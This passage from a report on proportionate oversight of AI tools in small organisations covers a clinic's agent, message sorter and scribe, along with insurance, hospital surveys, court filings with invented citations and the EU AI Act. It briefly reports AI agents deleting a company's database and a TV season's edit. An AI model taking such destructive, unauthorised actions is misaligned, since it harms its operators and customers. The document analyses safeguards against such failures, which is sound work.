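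The software has to enforce the approval. Prisma, which makes database tools, changed one of them so that when it detects an AI agent, it refuses the most destructive commands until a person explicitly consents. Prisma argues that this isn't enough and that an agent shouldn't be able to start a catastrophic action at all. Prisma has an interest in saying so, because it is promoting a new version that works this way, but PocketOS's experience supports the point.

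The agent makes about 40 appointment changes on a working day. Capping it at 60 a day means a fault that starts on Friday can affect at most 180 appointments by Sunday night. Spending caps similarly limit losses from tools that charge by use or issue refunds.

Grigorev's backups were gone when he needed them. He now keeps copies outside the system that Terraform manages, and every night a program restores one and checks that it can read the data. The clinic could test its backups once a quarter by having the contractor restore the latest one to a spare machine and a nurse look up ten patients. The backup needs a separate login that the agent doesn't have.

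A good backup restores lost work whether a person or an AI agent caused the loss. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a Swedish programme that lost its finished season in 2026 after a backup failed. Unnamed sources blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor". Whatever the cause, the editors had to recut the season from raw footage.

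Fallbacks include the keyword rule for messages, opening the whole routine pile before closing on Friday, and a line in the portal telling patients with chest pain to ring the emergency number. A printed list of tomorrow's appointments costs almost nothing, and a similar list would have helped the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS.

### People who approve too easily

Organisations turn first to human review, but it is a weaker safeguard than it looks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an Amazon engineer said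 colleagues had become so reliant on AI that they had stopped reviewing its code.

The evidence of automation bias is more mixed for professionals doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in. Seven of the 13 studies tested experts on tasks from their own jobs, and three of those found weak evidence of the bias while four found none. These results are encouraging for nurses and doctors, but they are hard to reconcile with the simulation in which primary care doctors sent more than a third of faulty AI drafts to patients unedited. The experts' attention probably matters more than their expertise, and a doctor has little attention left by the thirtieth message of the evening.

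The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let their overseers stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. Awareness alone probably doesn't do much. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), the best-studied remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed in 2021 that this reduces over-reliance, but that people prefer and trust designs that don't require it. If a clinic imposed the step on every consultation, doctors would soon skip it, so it is better to require it only for a sample of cases or a few dangerous decisions.

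Under the allocation rule, a review removes only the share of errors that the reviewer catches. If a doctor catches 30% of the scribe's omissions, 70% of the expected loss from omissions remains. The clinic can do better for allergies by keeping them in a separate list that a nurse updates and the scribe can't edit, so that an omission from the note matters much less.

### What insurance still covers

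Insurance doesn't prevent harm, but it can keep a clinic open after a loss it couldn't pay, so it may be worth more than the expected loss. Once the clinic has restricted the agent, its expected loss is about $2,000 a year, but it might still sensibly pay $3,000 for a policy that covered the full $2 million.

Ordinary insurance policies used to cover AI losses by default because they didn't mention AI. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over how far such exclusions reach, and explains that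 insurers want them because a single defect in one badly calibrated system can cause thousands of identical claims.

Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filings of generative AI exclusions up to the end of July. Nearly all concerned types of policy that small businesses commonly carry, and 2,369 were in force. A filing lets an insurer use the wording but doesn't show how many customers' policies include it. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at ISO's parent company, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

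It is unclear whether the exclusions would apply to the message sorter. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers systems trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". If the sorter runs on a large language model, an insurer could argue that it meets this definition, even if it only outputs "urgent" or "routine".

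Malpractice insurance would more likely cover a claim over a missed heart attack. An executive at The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that the company had no AI exclusion and would still defend a doctor if AI played a part in a claim, while some other insurers were adding special terms. Policies may have changed since that October 2025 report, so the clinic should check its own.

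Cyber insurance may not cover the agent's worst failure. Policies often cover unauthorised access, but the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that an AI system acting on access its owner granted may involve no hacker or break-in. Cover for a leak can also be void if staff paste confidential data into public AI tools, because insurers are treating this as gross negligence or a failure of stated controls, according to Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026).

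Specialist cover exists. Testudo, which sells through the Lloyd's market in London, designed a policy that includes injuries from relying on AI output. For the clinic, two hours with a broker should be enough to get written answers to three questions:

- Would the malpractice policy pay if the sorter marked a heart attack as routine?
- Would the cyber policy pay if an agent the clinic had authorised deleted its records?
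- Which AI exclusions will the insurer add at renewal?

### Refusing a use

Refusing to use a tool removes all of its risk and benefit, so refusal makes most sense where the benefit is small. The CV screener saves only about ten hours of reading a year, and checking it for unfair rejections would take most of that time, so the clinic should switch it off.

The sorter is different, because replacing it would take 500 hours of nurses' time. The chatbot falls in between. Staff would probably keep using it after a ban, but less openly, so the clinic refuses only two uses: looking up doses and entering anything that identifies a patient. It also tells staff which drug reference to use instead, because a refusal won't last if people have no other way to do the job.

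Some refusals should be conditional, with the condition written down beforehand. The clinic could decide to stop using the sorter if it fails on two of 60 test emergencies, and to stop using the agent if the vendor won't remove the agent's permission to delete.

### The clinic's 100 hours

| Job | Hours | What it removes or decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: restrict permissions, set approvals and a daily cap, restore a backup | 6 | About 90% of a $20,000 expected loss |
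| Agent: restore a backup in each of the other three quarters | 3 | Whether the backup still works |
| Sorter: a nurse reads messages with alarming words the same day | 10 | Some of the emergencies the sorter misses |
| Sorter: 60 invented emergencies, last year's 60 real ones, monthly tests | 9 | Whether to keep the sorter |
| Sorter: three random messages a week | 5 | Errors nobody has imagined |
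| Scribe: move allergies to a separate list; compare 30 notes | 8 | Allergy omissions; whether to keep the scribe |
| Chatbot: a one-page rule and a ten-minute briefing for 45 staff | 9 | Leaks and wrong doses, in part |
| CV screener: switch it off and read 150 applications | 10 | All of its risk |
| Billing tool: check codes | 20 | About half of $8,000 |
| Vendors of the sorter and the agent: questions and contract terms | 6 | Whether to stay with them |
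| Insurance: written answers from the broker | 2 | Whether to buy more cover |
| List of AI uses: ask staff, check renewals | 5 | New uses nobody approved |
| Monthly counts and incident reports shared with other clinics | 2 | Early warning |
| Held back for a failed test or a bad update | 5 | Decided when needed |

For the 30 notes, the doctor writes down the main points of the consultation before opening the scribe's draft, then compares the two. The four uses that could contribute to a death (the sorter, scribe, agent and chatbot) get a total of 50 hours, which more than fills the 40-hour reserve. If a bad winter takes away 20 hours, the billing checks should be cut first, which would cost the clinic about $4,000, an amount it can afford.

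Much stays unchecked:

- The sorter's miss rate below about 1 in 40, even if all 120 test emergencies pass.
- Emergencies that contain no alarming words, beyond the few in the tests.
- Most of the scribe's notes. A scribe that left out something important in 1 note in 20 would have about a one-in-five chance of passing the comparison of 30.
- The agent's individual mistakes, such as a follow-up moved to the wrong month.
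- Every answer the chatbot gives.
- The vendors' handling of patient data, for which the clinic relies on their audit reports.

The practice manager should sign this list, because leaving these things unchecked is a decision and somebody made it. An outsider, such as a board member, an insurer or another clinic's manager, could judge the plan in an hour with these questions:

1. Does every AI use appear in the plan, including those that get no hours?
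2. Does each probability have a source, or the word "unknown" and a break-even figure?
3. For each test, did someone write down beforehand what the clinic would do after a pass and after a failure?
4. If the agent ignored all its instructions, what would physically stop it from deleting the records?
5. Who last restored a backup, on what date, and how long did it take?
6. Do reviewers catch errors that a colleague has planted?
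7. Does the log of hours match the plan, or did billing absorb the time meant for severe failures?
8. Who accepted the list of unchecked risks, and what would make them reopen it?

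## What small organisations check in practice

Surveys show roughly how much checking organisations do, but few cover any like the 45-person clinic. The best evidence comes from American hospitals, which are mostly far larger than the clinic but buy many of the same tools. There is less evidence on small companies and charities, and only court records show much about what happens when nobody checks.

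### Predictive AI in American hospitals

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals every year about their computer systems, asking whoever knows most about the subject to answer. ONC, the US health department's health IT office, funds the survey and reported on the 2024 round in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (September 2025). Predictive AI is software that estimates a risk or sorts patients into groups, such as a sepsis warning or a forecast of missed appointments. Some 2,080 hospitals gave usable answers, and 71% had predictive AI in their records system.

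At first sight, most of them check it. Among the users, 82% had evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had monitored them after putting them into use. But a hospital could count towards those figures by checking one model out of ten. The share that had checked most or all of their models was 71% for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% for monitoring. On this stricter measure, hospitals differ widely:

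| Hospitals | Use predictive AI | Check accuracy | Check bias | Monitor in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Customers of the leading records vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other records vendors | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

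ONC doesn't label the measure used in its breakdown by hospital size, but it must be the share of hospitals that checked most or all of their models. No size group is above 75% for accuracy, so the groups can't average 82%. Weighting them by how many hospitals of each size use AI gives 71%, 57% and 58%, which are the "most or all" figures. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analysed the same questionnaire and counted only hospitals that checked most or all of their models.

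Size made much less difference than affiliation. Hospitals with under 100 beds were nine points behind the largest on accuracy, while independent hospitals were 35 points behind those in a system, meaning a group that a central organisation owns or manages. The records vendor also made a large difference. ONC's breakdown doesn't separate these effects, and independent hospitals are probably also more likely to be small and less likely to use the leading vendor. Still, affiliation plausibly matters because a 60-bed hospital in a large group can rely on a committee and analysts at headquarters, which an independent hospital of the same size doesn't have.

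The wording of the question also favours hospitals that belong to a group. Hospitals had to report what share of their models had been evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could count a test on patients at a city hospital in the same group. Sharing tests this way makes sense if the hospitals have similar patients, but otherwise the answer is misleading.

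The figures probably reflect fewer separate decisions than there are hospitals. For-profit hospitals reported nearly the same rate for all three checks (83%, 83% and 81%), although other groups checked bias less often than accuracy. A few large chains may each have given one answer for all their hospitals. If so, those answers are weaker evidence than the same number of independent answers would be.

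The gap in accuracy checks was smaller a year earlier, when 44% of independent hospitals and 66% of system hospitals checked most or all of their models. The share then rose by ten points among system hospitals and fell by three among independents. The fall may be due to chance, because only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, and a percentage based on that many hospitals can easily be off by seven points in either direction.

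Independent hospitals were also much less likely to use predictive AI in 2024, which offset their lower rates of checking. If 37% of them used it and 59% of those users didn't consistently check its accuracy, about 22% of all independent hospitals used it without consistent accuracy checks, compared with 21% of system hospitals. For bias checks, the figures were 26% of independent hospitals and 33% of system hospitals.

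Many respondents didn't know whether anyone had checked their models for accuracy (15%) or bias (21%), or had monitored them (18%). If these answers are part of the same total, as ONC's notes suggest, only about 3% of hospitals reported evaluating none of their models for accuracy. Some of the "don't know" answers must come from hospitals that did check, because an IT chief may not hear what the cardiology department has tested. But if the person who knows most about a hospital's IT can't say whether anyone has tested its sepsis warning, the doctors who receive the warnings probably can't either.

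Shared responsibility may be part of the reason. About 74% of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Four bodies might catch more problems than one, or each might assume that another had checked.

Everson and colleagues also counted how many of the three checks each hospital did consistently. A third did none, 47% did all three, and about a fifth did one or two. That looks more like hospitals either having a process or not than choosing checks to suit each model. A hospital that did choose by risk might test its sepsis warning thoroughly and leave its forecast of missed appointments untested. It could then be counted in the questionnaire as checking only "some" models, and so as one of the less careful hospitals.

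The 2023 answers were similar. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises an analysis of 2,425 hospitals by Paige Nong and colleagues, in which 61% checked their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to check them. Nong points out that hospitals with less money buy models off the shelf, which developers may have designed for quite different patients. These hospitals therefore had more reason to test locally but were less likely to do so.

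These analyses support each other less than they appear to, because they all use the same questionnaire series and Everson, Nong and Richwine often appear among their authors. About half of the hospitals didn't reply in 2024. ONC weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and region, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that ignored the questionnaire because they had nobody to spare for IT. The true figures for small independent hospitals may well be lower.

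### Scribes and other generative tools

All these figures on checking concern predictive AI, and hospitals have since been buying generative AI much faster. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of 2,203 hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% in 2024. Part of the increase comes from a wider question, because the 2024 figure covered only tools built into the records system. The 2025 figure for those tools alone is 61%, still nearly double the 2024 figure. The most common use was drafting notes from consultations, as the clinic's scribe does, and 73% of hospitals had software for this.

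Generative AI has also reached hospitals that predictive AI had not. Critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, were eight percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, after adjusting for differences such as affiliation and vendor, but they were no less likely to use generative AI. An AI scribe needs little more than a microphone and a subscription, so a hospital that has never checked a model can have one within weeks. Independent hospitals are therefore losing the protection they had from not using the software.

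Richwine and colleagues measured how many hospitals use these tools but not how many check them, so we can't tell from their work how many hospitals compare an AI scribe's notes with what was said in the room. Experience with predictive AI would help only a little, because a hospital can check a sepsis warning against what later happened to the patient but usually can't check a consultation note that way.

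In the 2024 survey, 40% of hospitals that did all three checks on their predictive models already used generative AI, and another 40% planned to within a year. Among those that did only one check, 61% already used it, as did 28% of those that did none. Everson and colleagues conclude that some hospitals adopt these tools without complete safeguards. The most careful hospitals seem to have been somewhat slower to adopt them than those that did one check, though the comparison doesn't allow for other differences, such as which vendor they used.

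### Small companies and new laws

Researchers studying small companies have mostly asked about compliance with laws. *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act* reports a June 2025 online survey of 651 Dutch entrepreneurs by KVK, the Dutch Chamber of Commerce. Half had not heard of the AI Act, 7% were well informed about it, and only 2% to 3% were actively preparing. Among firms with ten or more staff, 44% expected the law to affect them, compared with 22% of smaller firms, but almost none of the larger firms had done anything about it.

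The 2% to 3% who were preparing is less worrying than it sounds, because only three in ten entrepreneurs used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, so most had little to prepare for. But even if everyone preparing used AI, they would be at most a tenth of the users. Four in ten entrepreneurs didn't know whether the law would affect them, and the free online compliance checkers may not have helped, since most omit deployers' duties.

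Preparation for the AI Act is also a poor measure of how much an organisation checks its AI output. A florist might read every email ChatGPT drafts before sending it and still tell KVK that she has no plans for the Act. A recruitment agency might have a full folder of compliance documents but never have looked at a CV its AI tool rejected.

For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) conducted 15 interviews with representatives of companies and civil society groups and held a workshop with 15 participants. Several interviewees described firms that deliberately put off compliance until there was an authority to enforce it. Others said that some companies avoided high-risk uses altogether. A small legal technology firm said that "the smaller the organization, the harder it is to remain compliant".

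Doreen Soeder is head of compliance at Tiplu, a German company whose products include an AI tool for writing medical letters. She reported that customers had begun to put vague clauses in their tenders, requiring the product to meet all present and future legal requirements that might apply. Customers cannot learn from such a clause how often the tool gets a letter wrong. Soeder also thought that buyers did not yet have much expertise.

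Hacker and colleagues chose their participants for variety, so the interviews can't show what percentage of firms follow a given practice. The participants included SAP and BMW as well as start-ups, and many of them develop AI rather than only use it. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study. The firms that waited were right about the timing, at least, since the EU has postponed the rules for systems such as CV screeners. A small firm might reasonably regret spending its checking hours on paperwork for August 2026 instead of on testing its CV screener, because the test results would still be useful.

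The clearest figures by company size come from a survey about a different law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products that contain software. For its *SME CRA Survey Report* (2026), ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received answers from 194 small and medium-sized organisations in February and March 2026. It scored their practices from 1 (nothing in place) to 5 (measured and continuously improved). Medium-sized companies scored about one point higher than micro companies on average. Nobody was responsible for cybersecurity in 57% of the micro companies, while 93% of the medium-sized ones had someone on staff responsible for it.

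Incident planning was the weakest area for companies of every size, with an average score of 2.6. Among micro companies, 36% had no incident response plan, and one of the 53 in the sample (2%) had a plan that it tested and regularly reviewed. Medium-sized companies did better, but only 21% regularly tested their process or had built it into their wider management.

Of the measures in the survey, incident plans are the most relevant to the clinic's worries, because they help even with failures that nobody tested for. When an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, the company needed to know whom to call at its hosting provider and what its customers should do in the meantime. Micro companies are the least likely to have a written incident plan, although writing one takes an afternoon.

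ENISA warns that participation was voluntary and that the results don't represent small firms in general. Those who replied were probably more engaged than average, and 41% were software developers. A dental practice or an estate agent would presumably score lower. ENISA also didn't ask about AI, so the link to AI tools is inferred from how firms handle a related risk.

The only similar account for AI is much weaker. Abhishek Sharma, a consultant, assessed the readiness of about a dozen organisations that use AI. Sharma writes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that people in a meeting typically name three or four AI systems and then remember others, such as a screening tool that the personnel department is trying out. When Sharma asks whom they would notify and at what point they would suspend a system, "the room often goes quiet." Sharma sells assessments and so has a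 reason to find gaps, and a dozen clients are a small and self-selected group, but the silence is consistent with ENISA's figures on incident plans.

### Charities

Amar and Ramsay (2025) surveyed 672 British charities for the *Charity Digital Skills Report 2025* and found that 76% used AI or were trying it out. Only 20% of all the charities surveyed regularly assessed AI risks such as bias, privacy and misinformation, and 23% were updating their risk registers. If every charity that assessed the risks was also an AI user, about 26% of users assessed them.

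More charities (36%) said they avoided using AI in potentially harmful areas. For a charity with no technical staff, this may be the better use of time. A helpline that doesn't let a chatbot answer people in crisis doesn't need to estimate how often the chatbot would get it wrong. But this approach depends on the charity's idea of what counts as harmful, and Amar and Ramsay didn't ask which areas the charities had in mind.

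The 2026 edition had 807 responses, 71% of them from charities with incomes of up to £1 million. Civil Society's *Trust issues rise as charities’ AI adoption continues* (2026) reports that 79% routinely used AI, 44% were taking no action to manage its risks, and 36% of small charities had an AI policy. The 36% may overstate how many had a policy, because according to Charity Times' *‘Squeezed organisational finances’ biggest barrier to charities’ digital progress*, it includes charities still developing one. The same article puts the comparable share of large charities at almost four in five.

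In 2025, 37% of small charities and 68% of large ones were developing an AI policy. The share therefore stayed about the same among small charities, much as it had for accuracy checks at independent hospitals, while it rose among large charities. Different charities answered each year and the wording may have changed, so the comparison is rough. Charity Excellence's *AI Future Charity Report Part 1 April 2026* (2026) likewise found that AI use was widespread but that charities lacked policies and oversight for it. It attributed this mainly to fear and lack of understanding rather than opposition.

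Having a policy doesn't mean an organisation carries out checks either. The clinic's one-page rule for the chatbot would count as a policy, and so would a template that a charity downloaded and nobody read. Charities that answer a survey about digital skills are also probably more interested in the subject than those that don't.

### Invented citations in court

Surveys record what organisations say they do, but court records show some of the results. When a lawyer files a brief citing cases that an AI tool invented, a judge may describe the incident in a written order. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a public database of these incidents. In *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn selected from it 114 American cases involving lawyers, dated June 2023 to October 2025, and looked up the size of each firm.

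The 114 cases involved 129 firms or offices: 65 solo practices, 51 firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, 11 larger firms and two government offices. Solo practices and small firms made up about 90% of the total, but that alone is not enough to conclude that they check less.

The conclusion depends on how many filings small firms make, which Pfefferkorn didn't count. But Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so most errors of any kind would come from them. Excluding government offices, 116 of 127 firms had 25 or fewer lawyers. The table shows what that would mean if small firms made different shares of all court filings.

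| Share of all filings that come from firms with up to 25 lawyers | Their rate of AI-tainted filings, compared with larger firms |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5 times as high |
| 70% | 4.5 times as high |
| 80% | 2.6 times as high |
| 90% | 1.2 times as high |
| 95% | 0.6 times as high |

If small firms make 70% or 80% of filings, they have a higher rate, but at 90% the difference almost disappears. The right comparison might instead be with filings that lawyers wrote with AI, which nobody has counted. Counting by firm could also give a different answer. Two firms in the sample had more than 1,000 lawyers, and few firms are that large, so each may be more likely to appear than a solo practice, though each also files far more.

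The database holds only errors that somebody caught, usually opposing lawyers or the court. A large firm may be more likely to catch its own errors before filing. It may also be better at correcting a filing quietly before a judge writes about it, which would improve its record without making its filings more accurate. Large firms still make these errors. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* cites an April 2026 New York Times report that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms on Wall Street, had apologised to a federal judge for a filing with invented citations.

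Some of the pattern is due to a few individuals. Five lawyers, all solo or in small firms, appeared in more than one case and together account for about a tenth of the total. One appeared in four cases within 30 days. A lawyer who practises alone has no colleague to notice a bad habit, which may matter more than the firm's budget.

People without a lawyer had filed AI-invented material in 160 of the American cases in Charlotin's database, compared with 114 cases involving lawyers. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, a study of public defenders first published in 2025, cites a tracker that had counted 1,345 incidents as of April 2026, of which 803 involved people representing themselves, 509 involved lawyers and 16 involved judges.

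The number of cases has kept growing despite three years of news stories, court sanctions and warnings from bar associations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that one public tracker listed 2,203 cases in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. The growth doesn't show that checking has got worse, because wider use of AI could produce more cases even if everyone were getting more careful.

Paying for a specialist tool hasn't kept AI errors out of court filings either. Of the 34 cases where Pfefferkorn could identify the tool, 18 involved ChatGPT, but six involved AI tools from Westlaw, a legal research service. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. The study of public defenders cites tests in which AI tools from Westlaw and its rival Lexis gave incorrect information 17% to 34% of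 the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Those tools have changed since, but a lawyer who asked ten questions at the lowest of these error rates would have had an 84% chance of at least one wrong answer.

Invented citations are a common failure, and looking up the case is a quick and certain check. They are good evidence that some organisations skip even the easiest checks. They are much weaker evidence about failures like a missed heart attack, where looking up every answer, as a careful lawyer does, would take the clinic 500 hours a year.

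### Whether anyone looked for the worst failure

None of these surveys shows whether an organisation tested for the failure that would do the most harm. A hospital with ten predictive models could check all but its sepsis warning and truthfully answer "most". It could also test the sepsis warning on a random sample with only a handful of sepsis cases, and be recorded as having checked accuracy, just as the University of Michigan would be for its far larger study.

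A few survey answers come closer. Monitoring a model in use can reveal a severe failure if someone would notice it. Testing an incident plan and keeping AI out of dangerous areas both limit the damage from failures nobody foresaw. But these are general precautions, and the surveys don't connect them to a particular failure.

Researchers could improve a questionnaire without making it much longer by asking which failure an organisation fears most, how many cases of it the last test included, and what the organisation changed as a result. A clinic that answered "missed emergencies, 60, and we added a keyword rule" would tell them more than one that ticked a box for accuracy. An answer of "none" would also be useful, especially from an organisation that ticks every other box.

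Even good answers would show only how much effort organisations put into checking. To learn whether checking prevents harm, researchers would also need to count the harm, as is done in workplace safety. EU employers of every size must assess the risks to their workers, and national authorities count fatal accidents, often by size of employer. The counts have to be national because deaths are so rare at any one workplace. If 2 in 100,000 workers die in accidents each year, a workplace with 45 staff can expect one death in about 1,100 years, and 200 such workplaces together can expect one every five or six years.

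Comparing the rates for small and large employers is difficult for the same reason as with law firms. Small firms are common in dangerous trades such as building and farming, so a fair comparison has to be between small builders and large builders. Safety researchers can at least try this, because they know roughly how many people work in each trade and how many die.

For AI, both numbers are missing. If a patient died after the clinic's sorter marked a message as routine, the death might never appear in any public record as an AI failure. No one publishes how many clinics use message sorters, how many messages pass through them, or how many of those clinics have tested theirs with a mock emergency.

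## Whether proportionality leaves rare, severe failures unexamined

Surveys show that many small organisations check little, but not whether they would check the right things if they followed the usual advice to be proportionate. The objection to proportionality is that an organisation can apply it faithfully and still never examine the failure that would do the most harm. Nobody has counted AI failures well enough to test this directly, so the case rests on the reasoning itself, on how laws apply the principle, and on fields that have used it for longer.

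### Scaling checks to risk

Against proportionality by risk, the argument goes like this:

1. A deployer gives most of its checking to the uses it judges riskiest.
2. It judges risk partly by likelihood, and it estimates likelihood from what it has seen.
3. A small deployer will almost never have seen a rare, severe failure, even if its system is bad.
4. It therefore rates such failures as unlikely and gives them little checking or none.
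5. Without checking, it learns nothing that would change the rating.

If all five hold, nobody examines the failure until it happens.

The third premise is that a clean record is weak evidence that a severe failure is rare. Suppose 1,000 clinics each face a 1-in-1,000 chance every year that an AI agent wipes their patient records. On average, one clinic a year will lose its records, so after ten years about ten will have lost them and about 990 will not. A manager at one of the 990 can truthfully tell the board that the agent has never wiped the clinic's records. But at 95% confidence, ten clean years rule out only a yearly chance above about 1 in 4.

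The example assumes that the clinics fail independently. If the cause is instead a faulty update that reaches them all on the same morning, the average loss is still one clinic a year, but all 1,000 are lost together about once in 1,000 years. No clinic would get a warning from another's failure, and a long record without failures across the group would be little evidence of safety.

The second premise is easier to attack. A deployer doesn't have to take its likelihoods from its own history. It can write "unknown", rank by the worst credible outcome and work out a break-even probability, as the clinic did with its agent. A low likelihood is also not enough on its own to drop a failure from the list, because a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $2,000 a year, which justifies several hours' work. The argument succeeds only where the deployer underestimates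 the likelihood or uses a method that understates large losses, such as a risk matrix. Many organisations do one or the other, but they can correct these errors in judging risk while still giving riskier uses more attention.

Leaving a possible failure unexamined is sometimes the right decision, for example when its probability really is 1 in 10 million and the only available check takes 50 hours.

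### Scaling checks to size

The argument against proportionality by size is harder to answer:

1. An organisation's checking effort rises and falls with its size.
2. A useful test has a minimum cost, which doesn't fall because the organisation is small.
3. Below some size, the effort available is less than that minimum.
4. Small organisations together handle a great many cases.

It follows that a large share of cases can pass through systems that no deployer has usefully tested.

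The clinic's 100 hours for 45 staff come to about 2.2 hours per person. The table applies that rate to a practice with four staff and a medical group with 450, on the assumption that the number of urgent messages also rises with size. All three use the same message sorter and can run the same test. Testing it on 60 invented emergencies takes five hours and gives an upper bound of 5% on the miss rate. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 invented emergencies and 25 hours.

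| Staff | Hours a year | Share used by the 5-hour test | Share used by the 25-hour test | Missed emergencies the 5-hour test prevents in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 56% | 280% | 0.05 |
| 45 | 100 | 5% | 25% | 0.56 |
| 450 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.6 |

The last column still assumes that one sorter in five is bad and that the organisation replaces one that fails. For the practice with four staff, the test prevents one missed emergency about every 20 years. The hours it takes are worth $400 a year, so the practice would pay about $8,000 for each missed emergency it prevents, which most people would call cheap. But the test uses more than half the year's hours, and the manager might reasonably think that a poor return. Because the budget is set by headcount, the test won't happen even if every later decision is sensible.

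Testing separately also wastes time. Eleven practices of this size would together spend 55 hours learning what one could learn in five, if they all had the same version and similar patients.

### Low-risk sites and low injury rates

Government inspectors faced this problem long before AI. A risk-based regulator scores sites and sends its inspectors to those with high scores, so a site with a low score may go uninspected for years. In two 2012 articles titled *When Risk-Based Regulation Aims Low*, Julia Black and Robert Baldwin considered how regulators should treat low-scoring sites. They point out that many small risks can add up to a large one, and that a site's risk can change after the regulator has scored it.

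Black and Baldwin also separate low-risk sites that do nothing dangerous from those that do something dangerous but manage it well. The second kind keep their low score only while they are well managed. The clinic's scribe is the second kind. It is fairly safe while doctors read its notes and becomes dangerous when they stop, even if the software hasn't changed. A deployer that marks a use "low" should therefore write down what keeps it low and review that each year. Black and Baldwin studied how regulators work and didn't measure harm, so their articles explain why low-scoring sites can matter but not how often they do.

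The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows how a good safety record can mislead. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent and ignited, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's recorded injury rate in 2004 had been the lowest in its history, although three workers had died there that year. In 2007, a panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker reviewed BP's five American refineries and concluded that BP had mistakenly taken falling injury rates as a sign that it was controlling its major hazards.

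Injury rates mostly count slips, falls and cuts, which are common enough to measure every month but have different causes from an overfilled tower. The clinic's equivalent is the number of claims that insurers reject. The billing tool could improve every month while the sorter got worse, and if the manager reported only rejected claims, the board would see only the improvement.

Texas City only partly supports the charge, though. BP was one of the largest companies in the world and had the resources to examine the hazard. Shortly before the explosion, a consultant's survey found that workers there feared being killed on the job. BP failed partly because it didn't act on what its own staff could have told it, and more checking wouldn't have fixed that.

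### How laws scale duties

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The high-risk level includes systems that sort CVs, score exams or control safety functions in products. A deployer can tell that its CV screener is on the list without estimating how often the screener fails.

Deployers of high-risk systems have the same duties whatever their size. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. These include a death or serious harm to health that a system causes directly or indirectly,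 according to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

These duties can still leave rare, severe failures unexamined. Deployers monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", so if the instructions don't mention testing for missed emergencies, a deployer can comply without doing it. The duty to suspend begins only when the deployer has a reason for concern, and a deployer that never tests will seldom have one.

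Size matters much more for the companies that build AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, lets smaller providers of high-risk systems use a short form for their technical documents and scale their quality management to their size, but they must keep whatever rigour is needed to make the system comply. It also softens deployers' duty to train staff, so they must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Small firms also face lower maximum fines. For breaching a deployer's duties, a small firm can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower, so the limit for a clinic with a turnover of €5 million is €150,000.

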